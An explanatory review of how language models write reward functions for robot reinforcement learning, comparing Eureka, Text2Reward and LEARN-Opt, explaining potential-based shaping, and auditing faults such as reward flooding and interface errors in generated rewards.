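# Reward functions written by language models: how reliable they are for training robots, and how their source, filtering and use change the result

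## How a language model writes a reward function, and what would make it reliable

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function scores what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase its total score. Many simulated robots learn to walk or grasp this way. People usually write the reward functions by hand, which is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

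Since 2023 researchers have been using large language models to write reward functions. The model takes a description of the task and the robot's surroundings and returns a short program that computes the reward. The program usually looks sensible, but it is harder to tell whether a robot can learn the right thing from it.

### Opening a drawer by trial and error

In one example task, a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base has to open a cabinet drawer. Many times a second, its controller receives observations, such as the joint angles, the gripper's position and how far out the drawer is. It then outputs an action, which is a few numbers that move the gripper slightly. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. It is typically a neural network, and at the start of training it makes the arm twitch more or less at random.

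After each action the reward function gives one number, the reward. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number a little below 1. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) set it to 0.95 for some of its simulated arm tasks, so a reward twenty steps away counted for about 36% as much as the same reward received immediately. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common learning algorithm, runs the current policy for a batch of attempts, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how much one update can change the policy.

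The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open past some target and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward. It states the goal faithfully, but a twitching arm almost never opens a drawer, so nearly every early attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to work with. A dense reward gives graded feedback at every step, for instance for bringing the gripper closer to the handle. Adding such intermediate rewards is known as shaping. A dense drawer reward of the kind a language model writes looks roughly like this, with some names simplified:

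```python
def compute_reward(robot, drawer, action):
    reach  = -distance(robot.gripper, drawer.handle)   # in metres
    grasp  = 1.0 if robot.is_grasping(drawer.handle) else 0.0
    pull   = min(drawer.opening / drawer.target, 1.0)
    effort = -size(action)                             # discourage wild motion
    return 0.4 * reach + 0.2 * grasp + 1.0 * pull + 0.01 * effort
```

Ignoring the small effort term, a gripper half a metre from the closed drawer gets a reward of −0.2 per step. This rises to 0.2 when it holds the handle, 0.7 when it holds the handle with the drawer half open, and 1.2 when the drawer is fully open. Each stage earns more than the one before, so the learner is rewarded for partial progress. Both the weights and the choice of terms are guesses.

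### From a task description to reward code

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method that gave the model little freedom. GPT-4 described the desired motion by filling in a template, then chose weights and target values for reward terms that the researchers had already written, such as a penalty on the gap between the robot's body height and a desired height. A planner then optimised the resulting reward by recomputing the robot's next movements at every control step, so no policy needed training. The system reliably completed 90% of 17 simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model could only call ready-made movement skills.

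Text2Reward, three months later, let the model write the whole function and used it for reinforcement learning. The prompt describes the task in a sentence or two (a robot "needs to open a cabinet drawer", and the task is finished when the drawer's position passes a target value). It also lists the available variables and functions in the style of Python code, such as the pose of the gripper, the position of each joint, and a function that checks for a grasp. The prompt then gives general advice, for example that manipulation rewards typically include the distance from gripper to object and a penalty on large actions. Eureka, published the same year, replaces the hand-made variable list with the simulator's source code, with the reward removed. It also adds a search loop that trains policies on many candidates (proposed reward functions not yet shown to work) and has the model revise the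 best one.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study that reimplements 14 published methods in one framework, describes withholding the reference reward, the one supplied with the environment, as now standard. Text2Reward has a looser variant, in which the prompt also includes a verified reward for a similar task. That example can strongly influence what the model writes. In this setting, GPT-4 wrote a drawer reward that uses the same formula and constants for approaching the handle as the experts' reward for pushing a chair.

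Without an example, GPT-4 wrote a reward for opening a drawer in which one plausible line can reward the wrong behavior. The reward gives weights of 0.4 each to the distance to the handle and the gap between the drawer's position and its target, and 0.2 to a penalty for large actions. It then adds 1.0 at every step when the drawer is still. This bonus was presumably meant to make the drawer come to rest once open, but a drawer that stays closed earns it too.

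Suppose the drawer has to travel 30 centimetres and stops there. With the gripper waiting at the handle, the reward is about 0.88 per step when the drawer is closed and 1.0 when it is open. The stillness bonus disappears while the drawer is moving. At a discount of 0.95, an extra 0.12 per step forever is worth at most 2.4, so a quick pull that lasts even three steps loses more reward than it can recover. The robot can avoid this loss by pulling slowly enough to pass the stillness check, but whether that works depends on a tolerance set elsewhere in the simulator. The expert's version avoids the problem by rewarding stillness only once the drawer is past its target.

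Xie and colleagues nonetheless found that on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on generated rewards did about as well as those trained on the experts' rewards, or better. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, which if anything put the generated ones at a disadvantage.

### The reward design problem

What does it mean for one reward function to be better than another? The usual answer goes back to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in 2009, who separated the reward that the learner maximises from the score by which the designer judges the outcome. Ma and colleagues restated it for generated code. In simplified notation, the task is to find

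R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a reward function and A is the whole training procedure, which takes R and produces a policy. F is the benchmark score of that policy, for example 0.8 if it opens the drawer in eight of ten test attempts. E is the average over the randomness in training.

R affects this formula only through the policy it produces. How much reward that policy collects is irrelevant, and two candidate reward functions can't be compared by it because each has its own scale. The result also depends on the training procedure. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward may perform very differently under another learning algorithm, or under the same algorithm with other settings. Strictly speaking, calling a reward function good therefore requires saying what will be trained on it and for how long.

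The formula also helps distinguish four requirements that people often treat as one when they say a reward function "works". The code must run, a policy must be able to learn from it, the learned behaviour must be the intended one, and the result must repeat when training restarts with a different seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a run.

Getting a language model's reward program to run is easier than getting it right. About 10% of Text2Reward's programs contained errors at first, and returning the error messages to the model brought this close to zero. Eureka asks for 16 programs at a time, and in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. But a program that runs can still have the direction of an axis backwards, or keep giving intermediate rewards in a final state. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026),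 a review of the field, gives both as examples of faults that execution tests cannot rule out.

Rewards vary far more in how well a policy can learn from them than in whether they pass code checks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one round of Eureka on a simulated button-pressing task, in which the model wrote eight rewards and all eight passed the checks. After a million training steps with each reward, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never pressed it.

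A reward function can have the right behaviour as its optimum and still fail to teach it. Text2Reward's first function for stacking one cube on another correctly gives more for a finished stack with the gripper open (5 per step) than for holding the cube in place on top (about 3). But the trained robot placed the cube and never let go, probably because letting go anywhere except exactly on target cuts the reward to 1 or less, so most early attempts at opening the gripper lower the reward. For functions of this type, which GPT-4 wrote with an example in the prompt, up to two rounds of written human feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

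Intended behaviour is harder, partly because the formula covers it only as far as F does. Xie and colleagues asked for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, and the first policy did so in an orientation the user did not want. In their other example, a robot can open a cabinet by the handle or by the edge of the door, but using the edge is more likely to damage the furniture. If the score depends only on whether the cabinet is open, both count as successes. The instruction was vague in these cases. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. A small example would be hovering beside a closed drawer to collect a stillness bonus.

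A single good result could be partly due to luck, either in writing the reward function or in training on it. Training twice on the same reward function gives two different policies, so Ma and colleagues ran PPO five times for each final reward. The model also writes a different reward function each time it is asked, as the eight button-pressing candidates show. The review's scheme for judging generated rewards has five levels, from whether the code parses to whether it has provable properties, but none of them covers repeatability.

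### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, without penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start. There is a proof that one kind of intermediate reward cannot change which behaviour is best.

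*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces this to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 for each step toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1, so going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, without end. With no discount, that eventually exceeds any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2 and going to the goal is best again.

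Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state s. For the drawer, Φ could be how far it is open. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, add to the task reward the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(The letter F is customary here as well; this F has nothing to do with the benchmark score.) Now add up these terms along a whole attempt, discounting as usual:

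[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After T steps all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the first part, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes if Φ is bounded. The second part depends only on where the attempt started, which the policy does not control. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If an attempt ends after a finite number of steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) could remain and depend on where the policy finishes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the standard remedy is to set Φ to zero in every final state.

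The potential Φ can be badly wrong without changing the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's estimate of progress as Φ and checks the theorem on a toy problem with three states. Misleading potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the real rewards moved the value of the starting state from 0.9 to −5.05, but the best policy stayed the same.

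This strong result applies only to the best possible policy, not to the one a limited training run will reach, so a poor potential can still slow learning badly. It also assumes the original task reward is correct. The practical gain may be modest as well. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, though it was much less sensitive to the size of the reward terms.

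Free-form reward code does not have the guarantee, for two reasons. First, the theorem covers additions to a task reward, whereas generated code usually replaces the task reward. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs as reward replacement, for which preserving the original best policy is not a defined question unless someone explicitly links the two rewards. Second, the code can contain terms that are not of the potential form. The grasp term in the drawer code above adds 0.2 at every step while the grip lasts. These additions do not cancel, and nothing is subtracted when the gripper lets go, so the total depends on what the policy does. Ng and colleagues showed that any addition not of the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

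Experts also write rewards without this guarantee. For example, the hand-written drawer reward in Text2Reward's simulator is also made up of per-step bonuses. The lack of a guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer human-written rewards to generated ones, but it does mean that both have to be judged by training policies and observing what they do.

### Rewards from images instead of code

An AI model can also supply the reward directly instead of writing a program to compute it. A vision-language model, which takes in both text and visual input, can score how well the robot is doing from images or video of it. That score is the reward, so there is no reward code to inspect.

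Reward code needs exact quantities, such as the drawer's position in metres, and takes very little compute to run at every step. A simulator provides those quantities directly, but on a real robot someone has to measure or estimate them. A vision-language model needs only a camera, but it cannot score what the camera does not show, such as contact force. A grip that is about to slip can look just like a firm one.

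*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 22 vision-language models could rate progress, from 1 to 5, on 2,831 episodes from real robots. No model did well across all the tasks. In the paper's simulated tests, policies tended to perform better when they learned from more accurate ratings (a correlation of 0.83).

Some systems combine reward code with ratings from a vision-language model. In Reward Design Agent, one of the methods in the 2026 benchmark study, the reward is code, and a vision-language model examines frames of the trained policy and rates how much of the task the policy completed. The system uses these ratings to choose which candidate to keep.

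## Eureka's claim of human-level rewards, and what ten repeated runs found

Eureka's abstract claims that its generated rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. For each task, the figure compares the best reward from a search through hundreds of candidates with one human-written reward, so it doesn't show how good a typical generated reward is or what to expect from running the search once. In November 2025, two researchers in Brazil published an experiment that repeated the whole search ten times per task. On average, the resulting rewards did worse than the default human-written reward on every task they tested.

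### How Eureka searches for a reward

A script extracts the simulator code that computes the robot's observations, and the prompt combines this code with a short description of the task. The rest of the prompt contains general advice on writing rewards and an instruction to return each component of the reward separately as well as the total, because the later feedback depends on these values.

GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. This protects the search against faulty code, because even if half of all programs crashed, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000. PPO trains a new policy on each program that runs, and the program whose policy scores highest on the benchmark wins the round.

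The winning reward function goes back to GPT-4 with written feedback, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The feedback lists the value of every reward component and the benchmark score at about ten points during training. The prompt also includes rules of thumb, such as rewriting the whole function if success stays near zero, and rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component that hardly changes during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 modified versions and the cycle repeats. Each new prompt contains only the latest winner and its feedback, not earlier attempts.

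Each run had five rounds, with 80 candidates in total, and took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Ma and colleagues made five separate runs per task, so each reported result was selected from up to 400 candidates.

One of their examples, a simulated humanoid learning to run, shows the feedback working as intended. The second-round reward added the exponential of the robot's speed to the exponential of its torso height. During training, the speed term grew from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 identified the height term as having little influence. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for energetic movements. Late in training, an extra metre per second had added roughly 60 times as much reward as an extra metre of height. After the change, it added about five times as much. The benchmark score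 rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Another example is less reassuring. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and after reading the feedback GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 5, and above that it is

exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

This term is almost 1 just above the threshold but falls below 0.01 by a speed of 5.5, so the reward penalizes a narrow band of speeds and has almost no penalty for much faster spinning. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though this may be luck, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search. Either way, a search that selects by score cannot detect that a line of code does the opposite of its intended purpose.

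### What the 83% measures

The 29 tasks cover ten types of robot. Nine of the tasks come from the Isaac Gym simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 are for a pair of five-fingered hands, such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. The human baseline is the reward supplied with each task, usually written by the researchers who designed the task.

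Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract's "outperform" includes ties. The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52%, measured on a scale where 0 means no better than training directly on the benchmark score and 1 means as good as the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few were extremely high, including 11.98 for one reward for opening a cabinet drawer. Such high scores arise easily when the human reward barely improves on training with the benchmark score, since the scale divides by that improvement.

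Both figures describe the best of the five runs on each task. Averaging over five retrainings of each final reward does not correct for luck in writing that reward. The paper gives no success rate for ordinary candidates, but its curves for the best reward found so far provide indirect evidence. After the first round, even the best candidates were on average worse than the human rewards, and they did better only in later rounds.

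Some features of the comparison also favoured the human rewards. The PPO settings were ones that worked well with those rewards, and GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen much about the tasks, because both benchmarks appeared around or after the time its training data ended. Eureka also did far better on the complex tasks than the template method of Yu and colleagues, even though that method could use components of the human rewards.

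Two ablations (repeats of the experiment with one part removed) tested whether the search itself matters. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 32 first attempts without revising any. These did worse than two ordinary rounds of 16 on both groups of tasks. This comparison covers only 32 candidates, while a full run generates 80. The second ablation removed the separate reward components from the feedback, leaving only the benchmark score. This lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%, with larger losses on more complex robots. For this test alone, Ma and colleagues reported the average over runs instead of the maximum, because they considered it more informative about changes in the model's behaviour. The average is also more informative for anyone deciding whether to rely on the method.

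Some of the human rewards were also easy to beat. On a task in which two hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, the human reward led to success in 11% of attempts. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka this reward as its starting point, the search raised success to 91%. On every task where they tried this, the results were better than with either the human reward or ordinary Eureka. They suggest that human designers know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

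A reward function can be useful even if a training run that uses it fails. Ma and colleagues wanted a robot hand to spin a pen continuously. A policy trained from scratch on Eureka's reward could not complete a single cycle. A policy that first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, and then continued training under the same reward, spun it many times in a row.

### How well human experts write rewards

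How impressive "human-level" rewards are depends on how well the humans design theirs. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of only 24 people on trial-and-error reward design, from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). In that paper's main study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning designed a reward for a very simple task.

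The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour and could earn a bonus if their agent did well.

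With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was also best for the real task, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because that earns a small positive reward at most steps, whereas a trip to the food risks a series of −1s.

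The participant had rated each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the reward the agent could collect by staying in it. Most participants reasoned like this, and Booth and colleagues regard it as the main cause of the faulty rewards. GPT-4's drawer reward went wrong in the same way, by giving a bonus for a drawer that stays still. Almost all participants (97%) added intermediate rewards, although the available algorithms could learn the task without them.

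The benchmark rewards in Eureka's comparison are probably better than the ones written in this study, because the people who wrote them had more than an hour and most of the study's participants were students. But the study suggests that a reward can match a human expert's and still contain serious mistakes.

Booth and colleagues also measured how much a reward's success depends on the training procedure. They ranked 5,196 rewards for the grid task by the performance they produced, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). Many participants had unknowingly tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that worked much better with some standard algorithm. A benchmark's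 default reward has usually been tuned in a similar way, which gives it an advantage over any new reward trained with the same settings.

### Ten full searches per task

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) tested how much the outcome varies when the whole search is repeated. It compared Eureka with its own system, LEARN-Opt, on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. The rewards were written by gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. Each system made ten full runs per task, and each run had five rounds of eight candidates. This gave each system 400 candidates per task, as in the original Eureka experiment.

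LEARN-Opt differs from Eureka in what it needs from people. Eureka requires the simulator's code and a benchmark score with which to rank candidates. LEARN-Opt works from a written description of the robot and the task, and the language model invents the score as well. It does so in several steps:

1. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes something to measure.
2. It writes a program that calculates this measure from recordings of the trained policies.
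3. It writes a second program that ranks the candidates by the result.

Together these programs form an analyser. LEARN-Opt repeats the procedure to build a council of three analysers, which chooses a candidate in each round by majority vote. It uses three because one analyser may have a poor measure, and several are less likely to make the same mistake.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared the council's choices with those given by a human-written measure on 150 recorded sets of candidates from three of the tasks. Agreement rose as analysers were added, up to three, and fell when each analyser used more than one measure. They chose the final configuration based on these results, so human-written measures were used in designing the system, though not in running it.

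All training during the search used the same seed. Afterwards, Cardenoso and Caarls trained five policies on each of the ten final rewards, one with the old seed and four with new ones. The table gives the results for the new seeds, judged by human-written measures. For the first two tasks, lower numbers are better.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
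|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared angle error (×1,000) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant": speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Both systems' averages are worse than the default on all five tasks, even though each of the ten rewards in an average had already been selected as the best of 40 candidates. Most of the other candidates were presumably worse still. But the best of the ten rewards beat the default in eight of the ten combinations of system and task, though sometimes by very little.

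Eureka nearly failed on the cabinet task, where one of its original rewards had scored 11.98. None of its ten rewards did as well as the default. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to a gap between the task's objective and the information in the simulator code that Eureka received. The description given to LEARN-Opt included the threshold beyond which the drawer counts as open, 0.35, and identified the observation that gives the drawer's position. Cardenoso and Caarls had compiled this description from existing documentation and the simulator's source code. On this task, the two systems therefore differed in the information they received as well as in how they searched.

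### Why the best of ten can look good when the average is poor

Suppose that a run produces a reward better than the default with probability p, and that runs are independent. The probability of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single run succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Keeping the best of ten runs will therefore usually give a successful result, even though a single run fails four times out of five. Raising the chance to 95% would take 14 runs, which means training 560 policies at 40 candidates per run.

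The effect is stronger for single candidates. If only one in a hundred beat the human reward, 400 independent candidates would still include at least one such reward with probability 0.98. Eureka's candidates aren't independent, since later ones build on earlier winners. Even so, the winner can have a high success rate when the rest have a very low one.

The formula holds only if runs fail for separate reasons. If the prompt lacks something the model needs to know, every run lacks it too, and repeating the search may not help. This may have happened to Eureka on the cabinet, although with p = 0.2, ten runs in a row would also fail by chance about 11% of the time.

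The other condition is that the user can recognise a success. Cardenoso and Caarls used their human-written measures to pick the best of ten runs, so LEARN-Opt does without such measures only within a single run. They also picked the best run using the same results on four new seeds that they then reported, which makes that run look better than it is.

The size of this bias depends on the noise. LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward scored 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between seeds. An average of four such results has a standard error of about 0.18. If ten equally good rewards had this much noise, the top one would score about 0.27 too high on average, which is more than LEARN-Opt's lead of 0.16 over the default reward. The cabinet result is therefore weak evidence that LEARN-Opt found a better reward. On the ant task, the same calculation gives a bias of about 0.3 against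 a lead of 1.03, so that improvement is more likely to be real. Testing the winning rewards on new seeds would have shown whether each improvement was real.

LEARN-Opt's ten cabinet rewards averaged 0.36 with the seed used in the search, the same as the default, but only 0.15 with new seeds. The best fell from 0.82 to 0.52. The lower figures matter to a user who wants a reward function that other people can train on, but a user who needs only one working policy can keep the one from the search.

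### Could a small model or a weak learner explain the averages?

The choice of model matters, and a stronger one than gpt-4.1-nano might write better rewards. Ma and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered Eureka's scores. However, Cardenoso and Caarls considered gpt-4.1-nano comparable to GPT-4 for this purpose, and when they tried other models, several of them larger, nearly all the averages were still below the default. All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the strongest models available now.

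A variant of LEARN-Opt that keeps the small model but selects candidates with the human-written measure provides better evidence. On the ant task, its ten rewards averaged 7.01 on new seeds, compared with 5.30 for the ordinary version and 7.04 for the default. The spread between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Evidently, the small model could write adequate rewards for the ant, but the council often failed to choose them. The quadcopter results improved similarly. The human measure made almost no difference on the humanoid and the cabinet, where the writer model may well be what limits the results.

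Better selection can't fully explain the result even for the ant, because Eureka also used a human-written measure and averaged only 5.55 there. The written task description or LEARN-Opt's way of prompting for revisions may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Another problem is the learning algorithm, which Cardenoso and Caarls name as A2C (advantage actor-critic). A2C is related to PPO but doesn't limit how far one update can change the policy. According to the documentation of ElegantRL, another reinforcement learning library, A2C therefore needs careful tuning to keep performance from collapsing. Changing the algorithm could also change which rewards look good. When Booth and colleagues ranked 107 human-written rewards under PPO and under A2C, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, the highest for any pair of the four algorithms they compared.

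But the algorithm was probably PPO. Cardenoso and Caarls used the RL-Games library, where settings for PPO can name the algorithm "a2c_continuous". A user posted such settings in *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, and a separate line in them switches PPO on. Several other values in the post match those that Cardenoso and Caarls list. Cardenoso and Caarls took their settings from the Isaac Lab repository, and Isaac Lab's *Configuring an RL Agent* shows that the RL-Games file for the cart-pole task has "ppo" in its name. This isn't conclusive, because Isaac Lab also lists A2C as a separate option in RL-Games.

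A weak learner would have affected both sides of the comparison, since the default rewards went through the same training. It could have hurt the generated rewards more, because the settings came with the benchmark and nobody adjusted them for the new rewards. But the original Eureka experiment had the same disadvantage, so this can't explain why its winners look so much better than the average run here.

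## An audit of faulty rewards in grid worlds and simulated robots

Cardenoso and Caarls used repeated searches to measure how well an average generated reward does, but they did not examine what was wrong with the poor ones. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) classified the faults in generated reward functions and tested whether a language model can repair them after a short trial run. Their strongest results come from puzzles on a small grid. On four simulated robot tasks, the gains were modest or absent, and on two of these tasks the repair procedure repeatedly warned the model about a fault without evidence that it existed.

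### What one generated reward does

Nine of the 13 tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid of square cells. It sees a patch of 7 × 7 cells and can turn left or right, step forward, pick up an object or operate a door. In the task DoorKey-8×8 it has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the documentation page for this task, failure earns 0 and success earns

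1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

This sparse reward favours speed and never exceeds 1. The other four tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two, an arm reaches for a target, and in the other two, a two-dimensional running figure (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged hopper have to move forward.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the rewards. On the grid tasks, its code added bonuses to the task reward, whereas Eureka's code replaced the task reward. The bonuses were not potential-based, so they could change which behaviour is best. PPO then trained a policy from scratch, for 3,000 episodes (attempts at the task) in MiniGrid. Most conditions had ten seeds, each with a newly written reward function. The table gives success rates, in percent, over the last 100 training episodes.

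| Task | Task reward only | One generated reward | Generated reward after repair | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
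| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach (seven-joint arm) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

A single generated reward helped a lot on DoorKey-8×8, where PPO almost never succeeded without help. But on LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, it lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. That drop is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Success also fell on DoorKey-5×5 and FourRooms.

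PPO trained with the task reward alone succeeded in more than a quarter of attempts on the three grid tasks where the generated reward did harm, but in less than an eighth on the four with clear gains. Training once with the task reward alone is therefore a sensible first step. Hand-written shaping lowered the score on FourRooms too. Wang and colleagues suggest that intermediate bonuses interfere with exploration in open layouts with several rooms.

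An earlier version of the paper reported 64.3% for one generated reward on LavaGap and 88.8% after repair, which made LavaGap one of the procedure's successes. In the current version, even the repaired rewards do no better than the plain task reward.

Very few runs on DoorKey-8×8 also scored near their average of 58.3%. The standard deviation between seeds was 47.3 points, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 with that average, so most of the ten runs must have ended near 0% or 100%.

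### Three kinds of fault

Wang and colleagues labelled the main fault in each of 49 reward functions that had gone through repair. Twenty-three had reward flooding, in which a bonus at every step adds up until it outweighs the reward for finishing. Another 17 had interface errors, in which the code ran but was based on a wrong interpretation of the numbers or fields it received. The remaining nine had rare or mixed problems, and only one of them had shaping too weak to guide the learner.

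All 49 functions had already been sent for repair, so these counts don't measure how often generated rewards are faulty. The labels also involve judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same functions independently and agreed with the human labels on 35 of the 49. It recognised all 17 interface errors but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding.

A small ambiguity can cause interface errors. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left without moving it, and action 2 moves it forward. The model sometimes interpreted these numbers as directions of movement. The short prompt made this mistake easy because it listed action 0 only as "left".

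Other functions used fields that did not exist, which need not cause a crash. The published examples look up each field with a default value, so a field the model invented comes back empty and the bonus that depends on it is never added. They also detect progress by searching the simulator's messages for phrases such as "opened door", which fails silently if the simulator uses different wording. Hounwanou and colleagues had a similar problem on a 6 × 6 version of DoorKey, where the check for completed subgoals did not match the wording of the language model's plans.

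The main problem was interface errors in MiniGrid and flooding in the MuJoCo tasks. Flooding is harder to rule out with a simple instruction in robot tasks, because a dense robot reward like the drawer code consists almost entirely of terms that add reward at every step, while a grid puzzle has a few milestones that can each earn a bonus once. Whoever writes such a robot reward has to make sure that finishing the task always earns more than stopping just short of it.

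### How 0.02 per step can outweigh the goal

One of the generated functions for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for every step forward. Next to a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, this looks negligible. But the discount factor was 0.99, so an endless series of these bonuses is worth

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

This is twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting bonuses. It learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time.

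The value of 2 is an upper limit, since turning earns no bonus. An agent that walks around the edge of a 3 × 3 block of cells makes four turns for every eight steps forward, so its bonuses are worth about 1.33, which is still more than the reward for reaching the goal. Even an agent directly in front of the green square would do better to turn around if it had enough time left. The step limit makes little difference unless it is close, because bonuses more than 200 steps ahead make up only 13% of the total.

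A bonus of b at every step is worth up to b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ is 0.99. The prompt specified that bonuses should be small compared with the goal reward, and 0.02 is small for a single step. It also specified that each bonus should be given only once, but the model did not follow that instruction here.

A second function for the same task shows how flooding can stop progress halfway. It gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step the agent carried the key with the door still closed. Carrying the key forever is worth up to 1, whereas opening the door gives 0.25 and ends the per-step reward. An agent that has never seen the goal on the other side therefore loses reward by opening the door, although that is the only way to find out that the goal gives a larger reward. After 500 episodes of training on this function, the success rate was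 29%.

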